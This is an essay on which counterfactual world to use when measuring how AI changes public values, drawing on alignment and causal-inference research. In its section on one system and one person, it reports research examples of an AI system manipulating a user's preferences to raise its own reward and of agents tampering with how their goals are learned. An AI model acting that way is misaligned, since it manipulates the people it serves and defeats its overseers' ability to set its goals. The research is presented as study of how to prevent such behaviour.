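# Which World Without AI? Choosing the Baseline for Judging AI's Effect on Public Values

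## Why AI's effect on public values needs a comparison world

Public values are what a population considers good, right or important. They appear in opinion surveys, unwritten norms, law and everyday behavior, and they change. Großmann (2026) notes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that people may now reject views on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were widespread a few decades ago.

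Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of the newer things that may be changing public values. People put moral and political questions to chatbots, recommender systems (the software that picks the next post or video) choose much of what they read and watch, and experiments have found that talking to an AI system can shift opinions. To estimate how much of the change in a society's values comes from AI, one has to compare those values with the ones the public would have held in a world without AI, or with AI of another kind. The answer depends on which of these worlds one picks.

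The problem matters most in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human wishes or values. Alignment needs an alignment target, meaning the values or preferences that developers build a system to serve. Großmann, following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, lists instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets. Developers usually identify the target by asking people or watching them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people judge a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones people preferred. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) extends the idea to whole populations. Because attitudes and laws keep changing, it proposes that developers consult the affected public at intervals, for example by a vote, and update the model's behaviour to match.

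### The loop between AI and its target

Consulting the public again can correct an AI system only if the system hasn't influenced the public's answer, and it may have. Großmann calls this "performative target shift", adapting the older idea of performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the thing it forecasts. Predictive policing is a simple case of such feedback. Software sends more officers to a district, they record more crime because more of them are there to observe it, and the new records lead the software to send even more officers. In a performative target shift, the AI system changes the standard by which people judge it. Großmann suggests, for example, that years of dealing with AI systems might make people more willing to accept these systems acting on their own authority. A developer who then surveyed the public would find wide support for autonomous AI and would build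 more of it. Großmann presents this as a possibility and does not measure it.

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) described the same circle for recommender systems before it had its current name. The system infers what users like from their clicks, and its recommendations then change what they click on. Because new habits often produce new tastes, users' preferences change too, and the system learns the new ones. The paper concluded that aligning AI with human preferences is futile if we ignore AI's power to change them. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), most researchers in the field still focus on which values should count as targets and pay much less attention to how people come to hold them.

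Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, turned the circle into equations for a population in which everybody has a personal AI assistant. Each user has a set of values $V$. The assistant keeps a model $M$ of those values. There is also an optimum $E$, the values that would suit current social conditions best, and it drifts over time. At every step the assistant moves its model a little towards the user's present values, at a learning rate $\lambda$:

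$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,M(t) + \lambda\,V(t)$$

Meanwhile the user's values move for four reasons. They wander slightly at random, they drift towards the average of the user's neighbours, experience pulls them towards $E$ with strength $w$, and the assistant pulls them towards $M$ with strength $\alpha$. Since $M$ is a running average of what the user used to value, the assistant's pull is a pull towards the past. For a single user, when conditions drift at a steady speed $v$, the user's values end up trailing the optimum by

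$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda\,w}\,v .$$

With the paper's default settings of $\alpha = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $w = 0.05$, the user is 40 steps' worth of drift behind. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a "free user", for whom $\alpha$ is zero and the lag is 20 steps' worth. So the assistant accounts for half of the lag in this model. These numbers are not estimates for any real population.

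The distance between the assistant's model and its user's values settles at $v/\lambda$, or ten steps of drift at the default settings, and does not depend on $\alpha$. An auditor who checks whether the assistant still matches its user will get the same reading whether the assistant has held the user back by twenty steps or not at all. Good agreement between AI systems and present public values is therefore no evidence that AI left those values alone. Detecting an effect requires knowing where the values would have been without AI.

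### Counterfactuals, antecedents and baselines

For example, a family buys a dog in March, when the father walks ten minutes a day. A year later he walks an hour a day. The dog presumably caused some of the increase, but in June his doctor told him to walk more, and he would have reached half an hour on that advice alone.

"If the family had not bought the dog, he would now be walking half an hour a day" is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had things gone differently. Its "if" part is the antecedent. The comparison world is the year the antecedent describes, in which the family has no dog but the doctor gives the same advice. The baseline is the half hour a day he walks in that world. He actually walks an hour, so the dog caused a change of thirty minutes. If we compared only his walking before and after, we would attribute fifty minutes to the dog.

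A different antecedent gives a different result. If the family had bought the same dog six months later, the father would probably be walking an hour by now, so the difference is zero. If they had bought an old and lazy dog, he might be walking forty minutes, so the difference is twenty minutes. Each answer is correct for its own question, and the facts about the actual father and dog are the same in every case.

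For AI, the baseline is the public values people would have held in the comparison world on the date of judgement, the day for which one makes the comparison. AI-caused change is the difference between actual public values and that baseline, so the phrase has no definite meaning until someone names a comparison world.

There are four serious candidates for the comparison world. In the first, nobody ever invented AI. In the second, AI arrived a decade later than it did. In the third, AI arrived when it did, but developers deployed different systems. In the fourth, the technology is the same, but nobody used it to persuade, that is, with the aim of changing what someone believes, wants or values.

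The formula from Tomašev and colleagues shows that two of these comparisons give different answers. Compared with an assistant that exerts no pull, the default assistant causes twenty steps of lag. Compared with one that pulls just as hard but learns twice as fast ($\lambda = 0.2$), whose user is thirty steps behind, it causes only ten. Someone who imagines a world without AI will report twenty steps, while someone who takes AI for granted and worries about its design will report ten.

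### One system, one person

Alignment researchers have defined a baseline fairly precisely for the small case of one AI system and one user. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) start by observing that anyone who claims an AI system influenced a person must answer the question "relative to what?" They represent what a person wants with a reward function, which scores each action the AI system might take. The scores depend on the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their judgement. As $\theta$ changes over time, it traces a path $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$.

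They then assume that the system always has a do-nothing action available, and they write $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ for the policy of taking that action every time. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the person's paths under that policy, $\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$. A system that follows some other policy $\pi$ influences the person if

$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

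The antecedent here is "if the system had done nothing", and the baseline at every date is the natural reward evolution.

In their toy case, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, in which case he returns to his natural state or stays in it. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob wants the system always to show it. Natural Bob scores the first exposure at minus 100, and converted Bob scores each later one at plus 100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as they come in and plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert him and keep him converted.

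If influence means a difference from what would have happened had the AI system done nothing, a system can influence someone whose views stay the same. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, and it keeps showing him conspiracy material. Surveys before and after would record no change in his views. But without the system he would have drifted back, so by this definition it has influenced him. AI can also keep public values from changing, and this effect is visible only against a baseline that includes how those values would have changed without AI.

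Asking Bob again doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues point out that regular retraining on a person's latest preferences may fail, since the converted Bob will ask to stay as he is. Regular public votes on how AI systems should behave may fail for the same reason, if those systems have already influenced how people vote.

The natural path is a reasonably good baseline for measuring influence but a poor ideal, because what is natural isn't necessarily good. Carroll and colleagues show that the mathematics of Bob's case can also describe influence that looks welcome, and they name education and therapy as settings where influence may be the whole point of the system. They also tried building the baseline into a system's goals. Scoring the system by the preferences the person would have had naturally means giving up on AI ever helping people improve on that path, and it can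 still let some unwanted influence through. If any departure from the path is forbidden, the only permitted policy in most of their examples is to do nothing.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) used a construction of the same form four years earlier. It dealt with AI agents that learn their goals while operating and might tamper with the learning process, and it illustrates the solution with an envelope. An agent told to pursue the goal that was in the envelope an hour ago cannot change that goal, but an agent told to pursue the goal that will be there in an hour can write its own. If the agent is instead told to pursue the goal that would have been there in an hour "if we had not turned you on", tampering is again pointless, because forging a note doesn't change what the envelope would have held if the agent had stayed off.

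The general version uses a default policy $\pi$, which is a stipulated way for the agent to have behaved. For an environment $\mu$, the probability that $R$ is the correct goal is

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

Here $h$ ranges over the possible complete histories, $\rho$ is the original learning process, and $\eta_\pi$ is the corrected one. To calculate $\eta_\pi$, we work out which histories would result if the agent followed the default policy, find the goal it would have learned from each, and average those goals. The agent's actual actions don't affect the result.

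The default policy need not be inaction, though, and the formula doesn't specify which one to use. In experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, a simulated robot must find out from a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The default is "walk to the mother", so the correct career is by definition the one the mother names. In the version where the parents' answers are independent of each other, an ordinary robot goes to the father because he is nearer. It averages 5.2 points by its own scoring, but only 2.45 when scored by the mother's answers. If the default had been to visit the father, the same behaviour would have been faultless. The robot's score therefore depended on the choice of comparison world even in a grid of twelve squares, where that choice did no harm because everyone could see it.

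### From one person to a society

Carroll and colleagues say their model seems easy to adapt to a group, by letting the changing reward function represent the group's combined preferences. This specifies whose values are changing, but it doesn't define a do-nothing action, which they admit is hard to define in practice even for one system. A recommender that does nothing, for example, might show posts in date order or a blank page. Defining a do-nothing action for a society involves two further obstacles.

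Switching off a single system leaves all the others running. The definition of natural reward evolution treats everything apart from the system under study as background, which today includes a great deal of AI. Suppose Bob uses three apps, each of which shows him enough conspiracy content to convert him by itself. If any one of them is switched off, he still converts on the same day and in the same way. By the definition, none of the three influences him, although together they plainly did. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that several causes are each enough for the result, so removing one changes nothing. A regulator who asked what would have happened without each AI product, one at a time, could find no influence anywhere.

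People also influence each other's values. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, users' values drift towards the average of their neighbours' values. If one user gives up her assistant but her neighbours keep theirs, those assistants still influence her values through the neighbours. She is therefore a poor stand-in for a person in a world without AI, as is anyone else who doesn't use AI today.

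The other obstacle is that nobody ever had the option of choosing "no AI" for a whole society. Engineers can withhold recommendations from some of their users and see what those users come to want. But for a society to have no AI, thousands of researchers would have had to work on something else, investors to put their money elsewhere, and people to take their questions to other sources. Anyone describing that society has to specify what all of them did instead, and the public's values in it depend on what is specified.

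A simulation hides this difficulty because its designer specifies the rest of the world. In Tomašev and colleagues' simulation, setting $\alpha$ to zero frees a thousand simulated users from assistants' influence, while the optimum $E$ drifts as before. In a real society, AI may be part of what moves $E$. The researchers name rapid technological breakthroughs as one source of sudden shifts in what a society needs its norms to do. If AI changes how people earn a living, it may change which values serve them well, and setting $\alpha$ to zero leaves that effect in place. The free user therefore shows how values would change if assistants had no influence on the people who use them, which is a much narrower supposition than a world without AI.

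### What a description of a world without AI must fix

"Without AI" is therefore shorthand for a longer description. Two people who fill in that description differently can agree on every fact about the present and still disagree about what AI has done to public values. Who has the standing to fill it in for everyone is a separate question. The description must specify five things.

1. What the antecedent removes. "AI" may mean chatbots alone, or it may take in recommender systems, spam filters and machine translation as well. The antecedent may also remove only certain uses and leave the technology where it is. A wide definition makes more of the present count as AI's doing.

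2. From when. AI research goes back to the 1950s, and recommender systems were choosing what people saw online well before the public had chatbots to talk to. The earlier the two histories part, the more time they have to diverge, and the less anyone can say with confidence about where the imagined one ended up.

3. What takes its place. A substitute is whatever technology, institution or practice does AI's job in the comparison world. People without a chatbot might turn to a search engine, a friend or a priest, and these would push their values in different directions. To assume no substitute at all is also an assumption, and usually an unlikely one. The father without a dog might have joined a gym.

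4. What stays as it was. The doctor's advice stayed in the story of the dog, since the dog had nothing to do with it. Wars, elections and generational change are candidates for the same treatment in the case of AI, but only so far as AI did not affect them. If one holds fixed something that AI in fact altered, such as the kind of work people do, that part of AI's influence slips into the baseline and no longer counts as AI's.

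5. The date of judgement. Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. By the standards of 2000 it did what its makers wanted. If transformers later caused severe harm, someone who judged purely by consequences would have to call the same act misaligned. Changes in values depend on the date in a similar way. In one simulation by Tomašev and colleagues the optimum jumps suddenly at step 30. Just afterwards, users with weakly pulling assistants and users with strongly pulling ones are all far from it. By step 150 the users with weak assistants have long since adapted, and the others are still stuck.

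## If AI had never been invented

People who ask how AI has affected a society's values are probably comparing the present with a present without AI. To make this comparison, someone has to decide which inventions are missing, why nobody made them and what people used instead, even though it sounds like the simplest of the four comparisons.

### Which inventions are missing

Suppose a man stopped eating meat in 2016 after YouTube repeatedly recommended slaughterhouse films to him. Since 2023, he has also asked ChatGPT for recipes and for help answering objections to his diet. Whether AI made him a vegetarian depends on whether "AI" includes YouTube's recommendation system or only chatbots like ChatGPT.

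If "AI" means chatbots, which most people first encountered when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the man would still have given up meat in 2016 without AI. At most, ChatGPT has kept him from going back to eating it.

Suppose instead that "AI" means deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Many researchers turned to it after 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and by 2016 YouTube was using deep networks to pick its recommendations. Without deep learning, YouTube would still have recommended videos, but with cruder statistical methods. The man might have seen three slaughterhouse films rather than thirty, and no one knows whether three would have been enough.

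A wider definition of AI includes all software that learns from users' behaviour how to rank search results and posts. Search engines and social networks adopted such software from the 2000s on. In a world without it, the man finds videos by typing in a word or following a friend's link. He had never been curious about slaughterhouses, so he probably still eats meat.

The widest definition goes back to 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research. It also removes spam filters, machine translation and automatic fraud detection. Online life may have needed some of these, so it is hard to say whether YouTube would exist in this world, and harder to say what the man would eat. A cut-off this early would also change who makes up the public. Which child a couple has depends on the exact moment of conception, so decades of small differences in people's days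 would replace many of the younger people alive today with people who were never born in our world.

Official definitions narrow the choice a little. The 2023 definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses nearly the same wording. Neither definition mentions a date, but both plainly cover feeds that recommend videos, so anyone who relies on them cannot treat AI as starting in 2022. They also leave out some of what early researchers called AI. The Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules people wrote for it, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula, a kind of program that was a showpiece of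 AI research for decades. The legal definitions therefore come closest to the cut-off at machine-learned ranking, although they also include some older expert systems.

A late cut-off is easier to work with, but it includes all the effects of earlier AI in the baseline. If recommendation software helped to polarise a country in the 2010s, a baseline that leaves out only chatbots still includes that polarisation, and chatbots might look harmless when judged against it.

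### How AI comes to be missing

Epidemiologists have argued for years about how many deaths obesity causes, which is a question of the same form. Hernán and Taubman objected in a 2008 article that the question has no definite meaning until someone says how people would have become thinner. Exercise, dieting and liposuction might bring a person to the same weight but with different risks of dying. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* points out that it may even matter whether the weight came off the waist or the hips.

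Hernán and Robins illustrate the problem in their textbook, *Causal Inference* (2024), with a man called Zeus who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40. If he gains the weight by exercising less, a heart attack kills him at 49, but if he gains it by eating more, he has no fatal heart attack before 50. "What if Zeus had gained 20 kilograms?" is therefore too vague to answer. "What if he had taken this pill?" is a better question because nobody has to specify a further intervention that makes him take it.

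The absence of AI is more like the weight gain than the pill, because it could have come about in several ways. Governments might have banned AI research in the 1960s and enforced the ban ever since. People would then be used to inspectors in computer laboratories, so they might care less about free inquiry than we do and more about security. Or computer chips might have stopped improving in 1985. There would then be no smartphones either, and public values would differ for that reason as well. Or the right ideas might never have occurred to anyone. The public would probably hold quite different values in each of these three worlds.

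Hernán and Robins require only that an intervention be "sufficiently well-defined", meaning that no meaningful vagueness remains. A study of the effect of running, for example, need not specify whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise around the park, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference. Hernán and Robins admit that only expert agreement can settle whether an intervention is defined well enough, and that the experts may be wrong. The precision needed also depends on the outcome being studied. How applicants became obese may not matter when studying whether employers discriminate against them after seeing a photograph. Likewise, the reason for AI's absence would hardly affect how often scientists write "delve", but it would greatly affect how much people value free research.

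The computer scientist Judea Pearl rejects the whole demand. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argues that Hernán and Taubman confuse the antecedent with the instrument someone uses to make it true. He writes the effect of obesity on mortality as

$$P(\text{mortality}=y \mid do(\text{obesity}=x)),$$

where $do$ stands for an imaginary, minimal intervention. Nature sets obesity to $x$ and leaves everything else intact, including the bodily processes that respond to obesity. Diet and exercise have side effects, but those belong to diet and exercise. Physicians talk about the effects of blood pressure without saying how the pressure came to be high, and Pearl sees no reason to treat obesity differently. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* raises a related worry, that a strict requirement of well-specified interventions would stop obesity, high cholesterol and even genes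 from counting as causes. AI would presumably have to go the same way.

Pearl distinguishes the effect of a variable from the effect of a policy that changes it. In his example, no law can make everybody stop smoking, but governments can restrict cigarette advertising, and the effect of smoking on cancer is still worth knowing apart from the effect of advertising on cancer. A minister considering a ban on AI needs to know the effect of the ban, including the effects of enforcement measures such as inspections. Someone who asks what AI has done to public values needs $do(\text{AI}=0)$, which removes AI without adding the effects of enforcement.

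This seems right, but it helps less with AI than with blood pressure. Pearl's operator needs a model that specifies the variables and which of them affect which others. Physiology provides a fair part of that model for the heart, but nobody has one for AI and society. Pearl's reply to this kind of complaint is that the heart responds whether or not we know the equations. So there may well be a fact about what the public would value without AI, but we still have to estimate it.

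*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* reports a more practical suggestion from weight-loss researchers, which is to randomly assign people to several treatments that reduce weight by different mechanisms. If health improves by a similar amount under all of them, the weight loss itself probably caused the improvement. Similarly, one could try to estimate what public values would be if AI were absent because of a ban, a halt in chip-making or bad luck. Where the three estimates agree, it doesn't matter why AI is absent.

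A world that lacks AI only through bad luck is harder to imagine than it sounds. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. The steamboat had five claimants and the electric railway at least six. In a passage that Kelly (2010) quotes, they ask, given railways and electric motors, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?" They argued that an invention comes once a culture contains its parts, whoever the inventor happens to be.

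The list has an obvious weakness, since Ogburn and Thomas collected repeated inventions and did not count those that only one person ever made. But AI looks like an invention that more than one person would have made. Several people independently worked out backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, between 1970 and the mid-1980s. The graphics chips that made deep learning practical came from the video-game industry. Keeping AI out of history therefore means stopping everyone who would have invented it, not just one person or workshop, or taking away computers, video games and online text.

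This creates a difficulty that the obesity debate doesn't have. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, report that "twin" papers, nearly simultaneous discoveries by people working independently on similar topics, can be predicted from the publications around a scientific community. They take this as evidence that the surrounding culture limits which ideas people can have. If so, a culture that never invented AI probably differed from ours before the time when we invented it. Some of the difference between its values and ours would then be a cause of AI's absence rather than an effect, and comparing the two sets of values would wrongly attribute the whole difference to AI.

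The philosopher David Lewis held that a counterfactual concerns the possible world closest to ours in which its "if" clause is true. Hernán and Robins describe this as often useful but always somewhat vague. Here, for example, it is unclear whether a world with one lasting ban on AI is closer to ours than a world in which dozens of inventors all happen to fail. Pearl's approach gives a cleaner comparison. Under it, history stays exactly as it was until the cut-off, and every attempt at AI fails from that day on, with no explanation. That world is strange, but its public has all the same values as ours at the cut-off.

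### What people would have used instead

The best-known attempt to imagine a society without one of its main technologies concerns the railway. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), the economic historian Robert Fogel asked how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 if it had had no railways. Many historians considered them indispensable. Fogel began with the farm goods that Americans actually shipped that year and worked out what it would have cost to send the same goods between the same places by river, canal and wagon. In simplified form, his "social saving" is

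$$S=\sum_i q_i\,(c_i^{\text{water and wagon}}-c_i^{\text{rail}}),$$

where $q_i$ is the quantity of each shipment and $c_i$ is the cost per unit. To the cost of water transport he added the cargo that would have been lost, the extra loading and unloading, and the larger stocks that merchants would have needed for the months when canals froze. For farm goods the saving came to about 2.7 per cent of gross national product. Fogel also drew up plans for roughly 5,000 miles of canals that Americans had never dug because they had railways, and these reduced the loss further.

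Economists still disagree about how far new canals could have replaced the railways. In a 2016 article, Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated that removing the railways in 1890 would have cut the value of American farmland by 60 per cent, equivalent to an annual loss of a little over 3 per cent of national product. Their estimate of the total loss is close to Fogel's, but they concluded that new canals could have made up little of it.

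Just as Fogel included canals that would have been dug without railways, a world without AI would include substitutes that were never developed, such as better encyclopaedias, more librarians, or search engines funded with the money that companies spent on chatbots. But wheat is the same whether it travels by canal or rail, so Fogel could hold the shipments fixed and change only the cost. If a woman asks a priest instead of a chatbot whether to leave her husband, the answer itself will be different, not only its price.

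There is good experimental evidence on one substitute for AI, internet search. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 people in the UK to research political issues with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. Each participant researched two of four issues (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy) and rated true and false statements on a seven-point scale before and after. Research made people believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by nearly the same amount in both groups.

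The participants also rated progressive and conservative statements about the four issues, and these ratings are closer to public values. Researching an issue moved people towards the progressive statements, with an estimated effect of 0.23 on the statistical model's scale. The estimated difference between using a chatbot and using a search engine was only 0.02. Comparing chatbot users with people who looked nothing up therefore suggests that chatbots move the public to the left, but the effect almost disappears if we assume that the users would otherwise have searched the internet.

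In reality some would have searched and others wouldn't have bothered. If $p_s$ is the share of chatbot sessions that replace activity $s$, and $e$ stands for the effect of a session or activity on someone's values, the average effect of a session is

$$\sum_s p_s\,(e_{\text{chatbot}}-e_s).$$

If we take the estimates at face value, a chatbot session moves people by about 0.25, a search moves them by 0.23, and doing nothing doesn't move them. If every session replaces a search, AI causes a change of 0.02. If half replace a search and half replace nothing, the change is about 0.13, more than six times as large, even though the chatbot and its users are the same.

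Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the two groups changed their beliefs to the same extent, which is somewhat stronger than their data support. They decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 0.05 as negligible. For belief in true and false statements, the likely range for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The usual test of equivalence requires this range to fall inside the negligible one, but they count it as support that the negligible range falls inside this one. Chatbots could still have an advantage half as large as the overall effect of research, which was 0.26. Chatbot users also finished the two research tasks in about 18 minutes instead of 20, and people who can look things up faster may look up more.

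The trial's baseline also depends on what counts as AI. Under the OECD's definition, a modern search engine is an AI system, so the search group shows only what people would do without chatbots. A comparison with a world without AI would need a group that used printed newspapers or a librarian.

Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, likewise argues from a range of studies that a chatbot's effect depends on what it is compared with, and that even whether it is harmful or beneficial can depend on the comparison. One study found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, but the humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. A person with a grievance is more likely to take it to a spouse or a friend, who may be even readier to agree. In another study, people spent 15 minutes with GPT-3, an anonymous stranger online, YouTube or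 their own thoughts. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the stranger did, while YouTube and solitary thought did not reduce it.

Tappin accepts that different comparisons suit different purposes, but he thinks anyone who wants to know how chatbots affect society should compare them with whatever people would have been doing otherwise. This is a sensible rule for choosing substitutes, but the evidence it requires is hard to get. Browsing records miss what people do offline, and people don't report their own habits reliably. The AI Act also depends on such a comparison. It prohibits manipulative systems that cause people to take harmful decisions they "would not have otherwise taken", but Tappin could find nothing in the Act or its guidelines that specifies what the comparison should be.

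### Everything downstream counts

Once someone has specified which inventions are missing, why they are missing and what takes their place, attribution requires no further judgment. Every difference from the baseline is an effect of AI, whether direct or indirect.

AI can affect people's values without their using it. A clerk may come to favour a basic income because AI software took over her job, and an engineer may turn against wealth taxes because his shares in an AI company have made him rich. Townspeople may start to care about their river when a data centre begins drawing water from it. Voters may elect a party because it promises to rein in AI companies, and the party may then change the law on abortion. If none of this would have happened without AI, all of it counts as an effect of AI, including the change in the abortion law and any hostility towards AI itself.

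Because this baseline includes all of AI's effects, some common research methods are unsuitable. A researcher might compare the values of heavy and light users of AI, controlling for income and occupation so that the two groups are otherwise similar. But if AI changed their incomes and occupations, these controls remove part of its effect from the estimate, making it too small or too large depending on the direction of the part removed.

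Calling a change "AI-caused" in this sense does not assign blame or credit. The company that built the data centre did not intend to make the town love its river. An AI-caused change can also have other causes. Suppose that a law on basic income passed only because AI had displaced many clerks and a recession had emptied the savings of the rest. The law would have failed if either had been absent, so each caused the whole change, and their shares add up to 200 per cent. Showing that the recession was responsible therefore does not show that AI was not.

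### Values with no counterpart

In 2026 a pollster can ask whether it is wrong for a married man to have an AI girlfriend. In a world without AI, nobody would have an answer, because the situation would never have come up. The baseline for this value is therefore missing, which is different from zero per cent approval.

Medical researchers face the same problem in trials where some patients die. If a drug keeps people alive, researchers cannot compare their quality of life a year later with what it would have been without the drug, because they would have been dead. A standard remedy is to estimate the effect only for patients who would have survived either way. The equivalent for public values is to compare only values that exist in both worlds, such as views on abortion, taxes or children's duties to their parents. This comparison is well defined, but it leaves out values that exist only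 because of AI, which are the ones AI has changed most.

Another solution is to describe the new value as a case of an older one, since people in both worlds have views about marital fidelity, loneliness and what a friend is. But the result then depends on which description we choose. Suppose many people come to accept AI girlfriends. If we count that as a view about fidelity, AI has made the public more permissive. But if we count it as a view about whether software can be a partner, people may be as strict about adultery as before and simply not regard an AI girlfriend as a person.

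Fiction provides a partial baseline. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* put robots on stage in 1921, so people had opinions about artificial persons before anyone had built one. But an opinion about a character in a play has no consequences for the person who holds it, and it may tell us little about what she would think of her son's attachment to a chatbot.

Whether a value has a counterpart also depends on the cut-off. If the comparison world lacks only the chatbots that followed ChatGPT, it still has the companion app Replika, which dates from 2017, so some people there have already fallen in love with software and others have opinions about it. If it lacks all AI from 1956 on, almost nothing people now think about AI companions has a counterpart.

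### Estimating the baseline

Researchers have come closest to measuring a world without AI in the study of words. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) defines the "machine-attributable" change in a domain, such as the abstracts of a scientific field, as the difference between the language people use and the language they would use if nobody had taken up any machine-generated material. This baseline includes ordinary language change.

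The counterfactual that Liapis and Panagopoulos use is narrower than the absence of AI. Suppose a scientist stops writing "delve" because she is afraid colleagues will suspect her of using ChatGPT. She has taken up nothing from a machine, so under their definition her new style belongs to the baseline. Compared with a world in which AI was never invented, however, AI caused the change. They also point out that when a chatbot offers writers the phrases they would have chosen anyway, the language stays the same, although part of it now reaches people through a machine. Comparing that language with the baseline would show no difference, and only a record of where the phrases came from would reveal the dependence.

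Kobak and colleagues (2025) put a number on this kind of baseline for biomedical abstracts. They adapted the idea of excess mortality, which compares the deaths in a bad year with the deaths one would have expected from earlier years. For a word that was becoming more common before ChatGPT, they extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 in a straight line:

$$q_{2024}=p_{2022}+2\,(p_{2022}-p_{2021}),$$

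where $p$ is the share of abstracts that contain the word in a given year and $q_{2024}$ is the expected share. If a word appeared in 10 of every 10,000 abstracts in 2021 and in 11 in 2022, we would expect 13 in 2024. If it appeared in 40, the excess is 27. From such excesses they concluded that authors had processed at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts published in 2024 with language models. Yakura and colleagues, in a preprint that Liapis and Panagopoulos cite, report a similar pattern in unscripted speech. Words typical of chatbots have become more common there since the release of ChatGPT, and a brief experimental exposure to a chatbot's word choices was enough to make people adopt them.

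These estimates are good for detecting a sudden change over a year or two, but the method works less well for values. A straight line may predict the use of a word two years ahead, but it would have been a poor guide to opinion on same-sex marriage twenty years ahead. An excess also shows only that something unusual happened after 2022. Researchers can trace excess words to language models because the models overuse certain verbs and adjectives whatever the topic. An opinion on immigration has no similar feature that would link it to AI. A scientist can also pick up "delve" from ChatGPT without changing any of her views. Liapis and Panagopoulos acknowledge that, as one moves from words towards concepts, the changes matter more and the evidence becomes harder to obtain.

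Slow change is also a problem for trend-based estimates. Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that small amounts of machine-derived language can accumulate if people keep them in circulation. Suppose that each year the way a society talks about some moral question moves 2 per cent of the remaining distance towards the way chatbots talk about it. No annual survey would detect a step that small, and a researcher looking for a sudden jump would never find one. Yet after fifty years the society would have covered $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64 per cent, of the distance.

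The arrival of cable television in rural India is a better precedent for values. *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) used repeated surveys of 180 villages between 2001 and 2003, when 21 of them got cable for the first time. It compared the changes in these villages with the changes in the others over the same period. After cable arrived, women found it less acceptable for husbands to beat their wives, expressed a weaker preference for sons, and reported more say in their own lives. Some of them may only have learned from television which answers sounded modern, but fertility also fell, which a wish to please interviewers would not explain.

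Here the baseline comes from other villages rather than a trend projected from earlier years, so a change that happened in all the villages at once does not affect the comparison. The same design could work for AI wherever it reaches some places before others for reasons that have little to do with their values. But it would measure what happens when one place lacks AI while the rest of the country has it. People in a village without cable still had politicians, film-makers and cousins in the city who watched it. If cable had changed India's politicians and, through them, every village, the comparison would have missed that effect.

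The answer can even reverse depending on whether one person or everyone goes without. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American students how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their social media accounts for four weeks, backing the questions with real payments. If the other students kept their accounts, the average student wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. If the others deactivated too, the average student would have paid $28 to be rid of TikTok and $10 to be rid of Instagram. So although students seem to value these platforms when others use them, the second pair of figures suggests that many would prefer a world without them.

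Bursztyn and colleagues measured how much students wanted the platforms, not their moral or political views, but the same problem arises in any study that pays people to give up AI. Tappin notes that once nearly everybody uses chatbots, the friend you would have called may be busy with her own chatbot. Someone who gives up AI for a month therefore doesn't regain the company she would have had if chatbots didn't exist. She may also come to resent AI because she falls behind colleagues who still use it. Nobody would fall behind for that reason in a world without AI, so her resentment is another value that wouldn't exist there.

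## If AI had come a decade later

Several people were usually close to each of the inventions that led to modern AI, so a history in which AI came a decade late is more plausible than one in which it never came. Someone who thinks AI was bound to arrive may care only about comparing our history with the one where it came late, since AI arrives in both and the comparison measures only the effects of its timing.

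### What comes late

Suppose the public had first talked to ChatGPT or something like it in November 2032 instead of November 2022. This could have happened because the technology was invented late, released late or adopted slowly, and each case leaves different things unchanged.

With late invention, people come up with the necessary ideas ten years later than they actually did. During those years there are no AI companies, no fortunes from AI shares and no headlines about AI taking jobs. Other technology still advances, and computer chips keep improving because people want better video games. When the ideas come, developers can train their first models on much faster computers than anyone had in 2022, so AI might go from a curiosity to a capable assistant in two or three years. The public might therefore have less time to get used to AI, even though it arrives later.

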